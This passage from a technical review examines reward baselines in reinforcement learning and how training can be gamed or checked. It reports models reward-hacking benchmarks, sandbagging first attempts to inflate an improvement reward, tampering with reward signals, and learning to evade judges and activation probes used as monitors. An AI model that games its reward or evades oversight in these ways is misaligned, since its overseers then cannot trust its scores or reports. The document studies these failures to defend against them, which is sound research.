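Armstrong replied in a comment on the post that a penalty for building the helper deters the agent only if it is larger than the penalty for doing the work without one. Designers set the penalty's strength low enough for the agent to do something useful. If doing the work itself brings a penalty of 1 per step over 30 steps, and building the helper brings a single penalty of 12, the agent still builds the helper. A skilled helper could also keep its measured effects small. I find this answer persuasive, but it only establishes that using a helper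 may bring a smaller penalty, and the actual penalties would depend on the task and the measure.

According to the discussion, building a helper when the penalty uses rollouts amounts to switching to an inaction baseline that starts when the helper is built. The agent can benefit from this switch on the winding road, where the stepwise penalty may apply to every turn of the wheel.

An agent can't game the ordinary inaction baseline by doing nothing, because $I^t(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. Whether it can avoid the penalty by using a helper depends on what the penalty measures. If the penalty measures facts about the world, such as air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, the helper's effects count just as the agent's would. Naiff and Goel report that if it measures the agent's own abilities, a helper can get round a limit on gaining abilities but not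 one on losing them. The helper has to be outside the agent's control, since otherwise whatever it can do counts as something the agent can do. They add that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead.

An agent can shift even the inaction baseline in another way, by tampering with its own model of the world. Nobody can observe a world in which the agent never acted, so the agent may have to predict it with that model. Naiff and Goel warn that this gives the agent an incentive to alter the model until the agent's impact looks small. They found little research on such tampering.

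### Language-model agents

Side effects also occur outside gridworlds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The benchmark compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, so it doesn't require an estimate of what inaction would have left. It measures side effects but doesn't train models to avoid them. Researchers have likewise mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

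*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest test of such a penalty. It adapted attainable utility preservation to coding tasks and text-based games, comparing each proposed action with a default such as doing nothing or deferring, and kept violations close to a chosen target. The method filters the actions of a finished model, so the model cannot learn from the penalty. The coding tasks were also independent of one another, so an action in one task could not change the default in the next. No one has tested whether a language model trained against a stepwise baseline would learn to shift it.

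## How far does a baseline outside the agent's reach solve the problem?

An external baseline removes the agent's incentive to make the comparison easier, provided the agent cannot influence it. It does not correct a faulty reward, and it becomes less informative as the agent improves. Designers often respond by updating the baseline to track the agent's performance, which removes some of the protection.

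### What counts as external

The agent must have no way to change the baseline's value, even before the value is frozen. The paper mill's baseline was frozen only after the mill had allegedly inflated it.

The agent also must not be able to choose which baseline applies to it. Suppose designers estimate a model's success rate on each question from eight attempts, then reward later answers by how far they beat the estimate. If the model's true success rate on a question is 20 percent, it will fail all eight attempts about one time in six, and the estimate will be zero. An agent that could pick its own questions could seek out baselines that were too low by chance, without changing any of them. It would earn an average of 0.2 on a question like this one without having improved.

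If the baseline changes over time, the rule for changing it must not depend on anything the agent controls. A target can rise by one point every month, for example, but if it rises only when the agent does well, the agent can keep it low by doing badly.

A group mean fails the first of these tests, but it is harmless in the learning rule because it never enters the return there. The requirements matter when the comparison with the baseline is part of the agent's reward.

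### Putting a constant in the two-attempt reward

Suppose an agent makes two attempts, scores $x_1$ and $x_2$, and receives the difference. Let $k$ be the amount by which an extra point on the first attempt changes the second. Replacing the agent's own first score by a constant $c$ changes the derivative of the reward as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dx_1}(x_2 - x_1) = k - 1, \qquad \frac{d}{dx_1}(x_2 - c) = k$$

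A baseline outside the agent's reach raises the derivative from −1 to 0 if the attempts are unrelated. For the pupil whose September revision adds half a mark in June, it raises the derivative from −0.5 to +0.5. The derivative can still be negative if the attempts compete for time, but then the agent saves effort on the first attempt because that really improves the second.

A derivative of 0 gives the agent no incentive to do the first attempt well, so a designer who cares about that attempt has to reward it too. If SCoRe had credited the first answer with both rewards, a correct first answer would have lowered the total by 9. If the bonus had also used a constant in place of the first answer's score, a correct first answer would have raised the total by 1.

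Subtracting a constant from the reward for an episode doesn't change which policy is best. A constant baseline therefore solves the problem by turning the improvement reward back into an ordinary reward for performance, which also removes any premium for correcting a mistake. Response masking keeps that premium and withholds the credit instead. An external baseline changes what the agent learns only if the reward uses it in some way other than subtraction, for example as a pass mark, a divisor or the midpoint of a curve.

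### Measurements and targets from elsewhere

The external baseline that takes the least compute is a pass rate measured once before training. Abbasloo and Cheng measured the original model's pass rate on each question, but used it only to decide which questions to include, leaving out those where an opposing argument would be pointless. An error in this measurement lets in a few unsuitable questions. If designers instead divided rewards by the pass rate, an estimate near zero could multiply a reward many times over.

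Human experts can set a target, either a score or a worked answer, without running any model. Their target doesn't inherit the model's weaknesses, but it costs money and covers only the tasks they have looked at. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to compare the results with human-written summaries. One billion-parameter model beat the human summary 17.8 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and up to 78.1 percent afterwards.

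A baseline drawn from a separate comparison group can adjust to changing conditions. A utility could compare a household with similar households outside the payment scheme, so that a heatwave raises both the household's energy use and its baseline. If other learners' results set an agent's threshold, those learners must not share its network or work where it can hinder them, since lowering their results would raise its reward. Comparison groups also add noise. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 25 independent learners has a standard error of 2. A group that differs from the agent in some lasting way adds a further error that averaging does not remove.

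Leave-one-out averaging provides less protection than a baseline outside the agent's reach, though the two look similar. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. One answer can't affect the others, but the same policy produces them all, so the baseline changes as the policy changes.

A frozen earlier copy of the model can attempt every new task, so the baseline automatically allows for difficulty. It also helps to settle what a rising score means. In Self-Disagreement, a model defends its answer against an argument it wrote itself, and it could appear to improve because its arguments had become weaker. Abbasloo and Cheng never reward the opposing argument, but the same network writes it, so training could still change it as a side effect. They therefore also tested the trained model against arguments from the frozen original:

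| Final answers right after a challenge (percent) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, against its own argument | 60.5 | 30.9 |
| Trained model, against its own argument | 73.4 | 57.7 |
| Trained model, against the frozen original's argument | 73.2 | 57.7 |

The improvement is almost the same in both tests, so weaker opposition doesn't explain it. This was an evaluation, however, and no reward depended on the frozen copy.

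### Reference answers scored by the same reward model

*Preference as Reward* (PAR) puts a frozen copy into the training reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, have the starting model answer each prompt and score those answers with the reward model used in training. The new answer's score $r$ and the reference answer's score $r_{\text{ref}}$ then give

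$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. By default, the method averages over ten reference answers, but one is enough for good results. Raising the new answer's lead in score over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

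Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on about 33,000 examples, using several rewards. After one pass through the data, they had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below include an adjustment for length, and 50 percent would mean no change:

| Reward | Source of the comparison | Win rate (percent) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
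| Unshaped | None | 0.10 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | Model's own rewards | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Model's own rewards | 0.00 | 3,096 |
| Running minimum and maximum | Model's own rewards | 66.98 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | Frozen model's answers | 47.56 | 1,556 |
| PAR | Frozen model's answers | 70.81 | 1,207 |

PAR performed best, but its external baseline can't be the only reason. Rescaling by the model's own running minimum and maximum did nearly as well, while the log-sigmoid version, which also uses frozen answers, left the model slightly worse than it started. PAR and the minimum–maximum version both keep the reward between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues argue that such limits matter because very large rewards destabilize the value network's predictions, which leads to overly aggressive updates.

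Where the reference answers come from may still matter for PAR. With frozen answers, the reward levels off as the model pulls ahead of them. If the answers came from the current model instead, its lead would stay near zero, where the curve is steepest, and the reward would never level off. This follows from the formula, but the experiments don't include PAR with a moving reference.

The contrast in the table also depends on the stage of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. In further PPO runs on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, training without reward shaping collapsed while training with PAR stayed stable, but Qwen3-4B showed no evident collapse even without PAR. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which has no value network.

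In all the failures in the table, the model had found answers that the reward model overrated, rather than gaming a baseline. Scoring the new answer and the reference answer with the same reward model cancels errors that affect both, such as a generous score for everything on a certain topic, but not errors that affect only the new answer. If padding adds 3 points and the reference answer has no padding, padding alone raises the PAR reward from 0.50 to 0.95.

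Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report the same kind of failure in clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained a model on a reward model's score alone, the score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The patterns the reward model overrated spread to most responses, and even to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. If the number subtracted from such a score were fixed, training would still favour those patterns just as much.

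### The reference policy as an anchor

Many language models already train against a frozen copy of themselves. The KL penalty compares the probability the current model gives to an answer $y$ with the probability that a reference policy gives it. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$r(y) - \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. In practice, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token.

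The reference is usually a copy of the model taken after it has learned from example answers and before any reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a fixed baseline and notes that running it over every sampled answer can take a lot of computation. The baseline is a fixed function rather than a single number, so the agent can reduce the penalty by writing text to which the reference gives a high probability. But the agent can't change those probabilities, and designers want it to stay close to the reference.

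Ackermann and colleagues measured what the anchor gains and costs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with two kinds of reward: a program that checked the answer, and a language model that judged it. The figures are the percentage of test answers that were really correct:

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
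|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No KL penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

Without the penalty, a model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than it began. The penalty prevented most of that damage. When the more reliable program supplied the reward, the penalty only held the smaller model back. Its strength was not tuned for these runs, so a better setting might have held the model back less. The results fit a split among developers, who trained GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 without the penalty but kept it for Kimi K2.

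### What a reset changes

As a model moves away from a fixed reference, the KL penalty grows until it cancels the gain from any further reward, which holds the model in place. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs on reasoning tasks in which the KL penalty came to dominate the updates. It periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarted the optimiser so that the model could keep improving.

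After a reset, the reference is a record of the model's own behaviour, which makes it a self-computed baseline again. An appendix by Ackermann and colleagues works out what follows. If training reaches its optimum in every period between resets, the policy after one period and after $k$ periods is

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

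where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. Each period multiplies in the same factor again, so $k$ periods at strength $\beta$ end where a single period at strength $\beta/k$ would.

Suppose an honest answer earns 1, an exploit earns 2, and the original model uses the exploit once in a thousand answers. With $\beta = 1$, the exploit appears in 0.3 percent of answers after one period, 2 percent after three, 52 percent after seven and 96 percent after ten. The penalty never measures a large change, because it compares the model only with its recent past.

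This is drift rather than gaming. Each answer's return ends with that answer, so training doesn't reward the model for moving the next reference. Training could reward the model for doing so if one return covered several resets.

Resets nevertheless gave better summaries in most of the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. They usually reset the reference every 200 steps and used a stronger penalty between resets than in the runs with a fixed reference. The figures show how often a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for people's true preferences, preferred the model's summary to the reference summary:

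| Win rate (percent) | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reset reference | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

The drift formula doesn't predict this gain. In one comparison, a run with resets and a run with a weaker fixed penalty reached similar scores on the training reward, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets scored much higher on the gold reward. Gradually weakening the penalty towards the original reference also helped, but less. The proposed explanation is that continuing to train after the reward stops rising moves the model to a region where small changes have little effect on the score and the reward model tends to be more accurate, and the next period starts from there.

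On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets made little difference to the win rates of the two smaller models, which went from 16.9 to 17.4 percent for the smallest and from 27.6 to 27.1 percent for the middle one. They lowered the largest model's win rate from 52.8 to 49.2 percent. Resets also did not consistently help DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

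So drift is harmful only if the reward encourages bad behavior, and a reset doesn't show whether it does. The published gains are real but uneven. One series of runs lasted 1,500 steps, enough for about seven resets at the usual interval, so it provides little evidence about the effect of dozens of resets.

### How fixed baselines age

A baseline that is far out of date makes updates noisier if the learning rule relies on it. Suppose a model's answers once averaged a score of 4 and now average 10, with a standard deviation of 1. With a baseline of 4, nearly every answer has a large positive advantage. The average update is the same as with a baseline of 10, but the average squared update is 37 times as large if an update's size is otherwise unrelated to the score.

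A designer can avoid this drawback by keeping the external baseline in the reward and subtracting a group mean in the learning rule, where doing so is safe. Fu and colleagues do something similar when they train on PAR's reward with a value network.

A target that the model always beats is harder to fix. Suppose an answer earns 1 for beating a fixed reference and 0 otherwise, and training compares eight answers at a time. At a success rate of 82.5 percent, all eight answers beat the reference in about a fifth of groups. At 99 percent, this happens in 92 percent of groups, and the model learns nothing from them. A graded reward delays this problem but needs a scorer that can still distinguish good answers from better ones.

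Training on fixed examples can also teach the wrong skill. When Kumar and colleagues used supervised training on a fixed set of corrections, the model got steadily better at correcting the original model's first answers but substantially worse at correcting its own new ones, because it was now making different mistakes. In some runs of SCoRe, they therefore trained the model to correct a mixture of its own first answers and others sampled from the original model. They report that the mixture can help substantially, especially when training data are limited. They added the original model's answers for variety, but the model also can't spoil those answers, because the original model is frozen.

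### Moving the baseline by a rule

A moving baseline is meant to keep the task at the right difficulty for the learner, which is why ScheduleNet and the box-packing work compare each agent with its own results. Fixing the baseline permanently would lose that benefit to prevent a kind of gaming that ordinary episode-by-episode training seldom rewards.

A schedule of target values, written before training, keeps some of the benefit and meets every requirement for an external baseline, but designers have to guess how fast the agent will learn. Scheduling only the reset times solves less of the problem. If the program resets the baseline every 200 steps, the agent can't influence when it changes, but the agent's behaviour still determines the new value. Some earlier work triggered resets when the reward stopped rising, which lets the agent influence both the timing and the value.

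Designers can also set the new baseline from the model's results on held-out questions, which it never trains on. Memorised answers then don't inflate the baseline, and no single training answer can move it. However, the test earns no reward and sets later targets, so a model could gain by scoring low on it. The test is safe as long as its answers never enter an update, because training then can't directly reinforce bad ones. That protection would not cover a program that selects among learners by their later improvement, or a model able to recognise the test and plan ahead. Measuring a frozen copy from before the improvement reward was introduced avoids both problems, though the baseline is older.

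Another compromise is to average a fixed baseline with a moving one. If a running average would leave an agent 9 percent of what good work would earn under a fixed baseline, an equal mix of the two would leave 55 percent. An agent whose unrewarded first result sets the starting average would still gain by lowering that result, but only half as much.

The program can use the held-out questions to check the current model before making it the new reference policy, and go ahead only if the model still does well on this test, which the training reward doesn't score. In the example where an exploit spreads from one answer in a thousand to half of them, such a test could stop the drift after a few periods, provided it distinguishes the exploit from honest work.

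## What do audits and independent reward checks add?

An audit can show whether a rising reward comes from better work or from an easier comparison, which the reward alone can't show. Designers can also build a check into the reward so that cheating earns less. Training then favours any behaviour that evades the check. Models have learned to do this in several experiments, although some imperfect checks still worked.

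### Why relative reward can mislead

A rising relative reward can come entirely from a falling baseline. The numbers below are invented. They describe a model that makes two attempts at each task and earns the difference between its scores:

| Training step | First attempt (the baseline) | Second attempt | Relative reward | Score on single-attempt tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
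| 100 | 42 | 59 | 17 | 51 |
| 200 | 26 | 56 | 30 | 51 |
| 300 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 52 |

The relative reward quadruples while the final answers get worse. The score on the second attempt, which measures absolute performance, falls by 8 points. The reward still rises by 32 points because the baseline falls by 40.

The last column gives the model's performance when its result doesn't set a baseline. It stays near 50, so the model is holding back on first attempts and has not lost the ability to do the task. This test works only if the model can tell the two settings apart, for instance because the prompt mentions a second attempt. Otherwise the model would also do badly on its only attempt and score about 10, just as if it had lost the ability. A short period of training on absolute scores might then tell these cases apart, because a model that still has the ability should recover faster than one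 that has to relearn it.

### An audit in four steps

Someone with access to the training records can check for a gamed baseline as follows:

1. Log the baseline separately. For every episode, record the raw result, the baseline, any normaliser and the reward. Track them on a fixed set of tasks, since harder tasks also lower a baseline that comes from the agent's own results.
2. Recompute the baseline from stored outputs, using a clean copy of the grading program on a machine the agent never used. If the new value differs from the logged one, either the program has a bug or the agent interfered with the grading.
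3. Score the outputs against a held-out measure that never enters the reward.
4. Compare the run with one trained without the relative term, from the same starting model, on the same data and for the same number of steps.

The second step catches tampering but not deliberate underperformance, because the low grade for an intentionally bad answer is correct. Running times also can't be determined from stored outputs, so the auditor has to rerun the reference program to check a speed-up score.

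A held-out measure exposed a hack at the AI company Poolside. Martin's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, rose 20 percent over a weekend to about 64 percent. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The hacks Martin describes include searching a project's version history and finding its reference solution on GitHub.

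Held-out tests can miss cheating or flag honest attempts. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and withheld 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a program that didn't solve the problem in general. Some honest attempts failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. A gap between visible and hidden scores is therefore a reason to read the program.

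The fourth step takes the most compute because it needs several runs of each kind. If a reward rule leads to gaming in a third of runs, there is a 30 percent chance that none of three runs will show it, but less than a 2 percent chance with ten runs. The comparison also has to use absolute scores at the same training step, as Abbasloo and Cheng did with first answers.

### The GSO hack detector

The GSO (Global Software Optimization) benchmark uses an external baseline but still gave agents many opportunities to cheat. In each of its 102 tasks, an agent tries to speed up an old version of a real program that an expert later made faster. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counts a patch as successful if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 percent of the expert's speed-up.

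GSO also averages speed-ups with the harmonic mean, which is hard to game. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean of the two speed-ups is 10, which looks excellent, but the harmonic mean is 0.2.

The agent can't change the expert's result, but it can cheat to get its own. In one case, OpenAI's o3 added a file that Python runs automatically on start-up. The file hid the code under test and loaded a copy of the same library that o3 had modified, so the benchmark never measured the intended code. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, and its patch checked only three of them. It would wrongly return rows 0 to 4 for a list of rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, but the tests contained no such list.

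Shetty and Jain (2025) therefore added a detector. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric that defines gaming. It then asks GPT-5 several times, independently, whether the agent's patch is a hack, and takes the majority verdict.

On average, the detector classed 30 percent of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught some of these, but hacks that passed the tests made up 18 percent of attempts, and up to 30 percent for reasoning models such as o3. Most were too slow to count as successes, and those that met the 95 percent threshold made up 1 to 5 percent of attempts. Even so, o3 fell from second to sixth place when the benchmark deducted hacks. The models hacked even though the prompt, as reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, tells agents not to over-optimise for the specific inputs in the test script.

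Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, but their announcement gives no error rates. Checking flagged patches can reveal false alarms but not hacks the detector missed. The verdicts also depend on the rubric. For example, one GPT-5 patch stores the exponential of each of the 65,536 numbers that a 16-bit format can represent. The stored answers are right for every possible input, but Shetty and Jain call the patch a hack because it replaces a general function with a special case.

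Majority voting removes only random errors. If each query is wrong 10 percent of the time independently, a majority of five is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five are wrong about the same patches, the error rate stays at 10 percent.

Other benchmarks give a rough idea of how accurate such judges are. On problems with clear rules, Gabor and colleagues' GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged one program and missed no known hacks. On the few ambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged two programs and missed two hacks. Their data contained only 12 known hacks, and people mainly reviewed programs that an automated method had flagged, so there may be more hacks that nobody found.

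*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. But in a human review that concentrated on difficult cases, their shared verdict matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases, so two different models can make the same mistake. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports that judges do poorly when they see a single record of an agent's work and better when they compare several, particularly when some are honest and others gamed. An agent's false statements about its own work can also mislead judges.

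GSO's leaderboard shows the corrected score in a separate column. No model trains on GSO's verdict, so none is rewarded for changing it.

### Putting a monitor into the reward

In December 2025, researchers published experiments in which the verdict does enter training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve medium and hard programming problems. A correct program earned 3 points and properly formatted code earned 0.5. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could exploit this by writing its own version, which then replaced the real one.

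Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 percent of answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked 79 percent of the test problems, and in another 14 percent it gave a correct answer but also replaced the test function.

The researchers tried two responses to a suspected hack. A penalty subtracted 3 points, and screening left the answer out of the update. They combined these with several monitors, with three runs for each combination:

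- With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0 percent and screening at 0.9 percent. Both models then solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.
- With a monitor whose verdicts were wrong at random 10 percent of the time, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, prevented hacking completely when combined with the penalty. With screening, one run hacked.
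- Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, gave some protection with the penalty, but two of the three screening runs hacked. Coding ability suffered with both.

They also tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds a prompt that encourages the hack during training and removes it afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the prompt. Results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best also harmed coding performance the most.

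Screening can fail because it shrinks the batch. In one run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The judge flagged nearly everything, so the hacks it missed made up almost all of the remaining training data.

The penalty can fail for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. Let $m$ be the share of hacks the monitor misses, $f$ the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and $q$ the model's chance of solving the problem. The average rewards are

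$$\text{hack: } 0.5 + 3m, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3q - 3f$$

so honesty pays when

$$q > m + f$$

If the monitor misses 10 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, a hack earns 0.8. An honest attempt at a problem earns more only if the model solves over 20 percent of such problems, and Qwen3-4B solved about 20 percent of the training problems at the start of training. On a problem the model can't solve at all, hacking still earns more than an honest attempt even if the monitor misses very few hacks.

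The researchers suggested a penalty of 4 points. With the same error rates, a hack would then earn −0.1 and an honest attempt 0.1, even on an impossible problem. But each false alarm would also take more points from the model's reward.

The inequality also fits later results. In a follow-up to these experiments, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found less hacking when training included easier problems. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) found the same for one of the two other small models they trained with a similar loophole.

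### Does the check become the new target?

The usual objection to putting a check into the reward is that the model will learn to satisfy the check, and the follow-up by Wong and colleagues supports this objection. They used ten runs per setting, trained for twice as long, and replaced the monitors with a larger judge and a probe trained on data from other tasks. This time, most runs learned to hack despite the penalty. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

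Explanations could mislead the judge. Explanatory text followed the code in 5 percent of hacks without a monitor and 29 percent with the judge. The share of hacks that printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 percent. But each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so neither explains much of the failure by itself.

When trained against the probe, the model first drifted towards hacks that the probe already missed. Later its internal activations also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The model received only a reward penalty and no direct information about how the probe worked.

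An older experiment had a similar outcome. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the agent's reward. The agent could push the blocks, and a standard agent tampered with them in 78 percent of episodes. The researchers trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by another standard agent. They then trained a new agent with the detector's verdict added to its reward as a penalty. This agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent of episodes it did so without being detected.

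But a check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and made their errors at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. Nobody can build such a monitor without already knowing which answers are hacks, so the result mainly helps explain why real monitors fail. It suggests that the number of mistakes a check makes before training matters less than whether those mistakes follow a pattern the model can find.

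Some realistic checks held up better. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. A probe trained on hacks from the same task suppressed hacking in all the runs that had supplied its training data, and in new runs too. In the new runs, the model's activations still moved away from the probe, so a low hacking rate did not mean that the model had stopped learning to evade the probe. In two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, better-designed monitors sometimes brought hacking down to its level before training. In the kernel experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, models kept improving only when the check was part of the reward.

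Wu and Tang also report a partial success. They score each answer by how strongly the model's activations point in a "shortcut" direction, which they derived from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. Answers that score above their group's average lose part of their reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the better version, hacking fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. The share of test problems solved without the loophole rose from 1.2 to 12.0 percent for Phi-4-mini and from 1.9 to 5.1 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

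This check also uses a baseline computed from the model's own answers, the group's average shortcut score. If every answer in a group is a hack, the average is high, and only the hacks that score above it lose any reward. The penalty then favors some hacks over others but no longer discourages hacking. Wu and Tang also found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, but they compared models that had not trained against it, so the finding doesn't rule out that a model trained against it could learn to evade it.

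The experiments support the objection for checks with systematic weaknesses, which include most judges and probes a designer could buy or build today. The practical answer is to keep a second check out of the reward. In a follow-up run of 400 steps with 256 answers each, the model has about 100,000 chances to learn from the monitor's verdict, while a check used only to decide whether to release the finished model produces a single verdict. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector in this way.

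Even then, developers can accidentally select for models that evade the check. If a check misses 5 percent of bad models and developers keep retraining until a model passes, there is a 64 percent chance that a bad one will pass within 20 tries. The second check should also work differently from the first, since an answer that fools one language-model judge may well fool another.

### Decoupled approval

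Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on recognising tampering. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training then adjusts only the query's probability, according to the rating. The supervisor judges an action's long-term merit, so the discount factor can be 0.

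Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing a block adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent is rated on the action it carries out, pushing earns 10 and collecting earns 1. Now suppose the action to be rated is drawn independently of the action carried out, with a 50 percent chance of each action in both draws. The extra 10 is then added half the time regardless of which action is rated, so collecting gets an average of 6 and pushing gets 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

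The proof is the one that makes ordinary baselines harmless. Write $k$ for the query, $a$ for the action carried out, $\delta(k)$ for the honest rating and $c(a)$ for the distortion. Because the draws are independent, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c(a)\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\right]$$

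and the last factor is zero. The distortion has become a number that doesn't depend on the action under evaluation.

In the apple world, the results for the policy-gradient agents were:

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering (percent) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78 | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6 | 14.8 |

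The agents in the first and last rows used a form of Q-learning, unlike the others. Most of the improvement came with approval, which removes the incentive to set up future tampering. Decoupling lowered the rate to that of an agent that gained nothing by tampering and moved the blocks only incidentally. The rates are averages over two runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which designers seldom have. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose consequences nobody sees.

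The proof also assumes that tampering raises the rating of every query equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own rating.

Both cases occur when a model writes fast code. A harness could draw two answers to a task and score one using a reference time measured alongside the other. An answer that slowed the reference would then multiply the other answer's score, whatever that answer contained, so on average training would not favour slowing the reference. This follows from the same argument, but no published harness appears to use this design. Decoupling would not prevent an answer from hiding its own work from the timer, because that raises only its own score.
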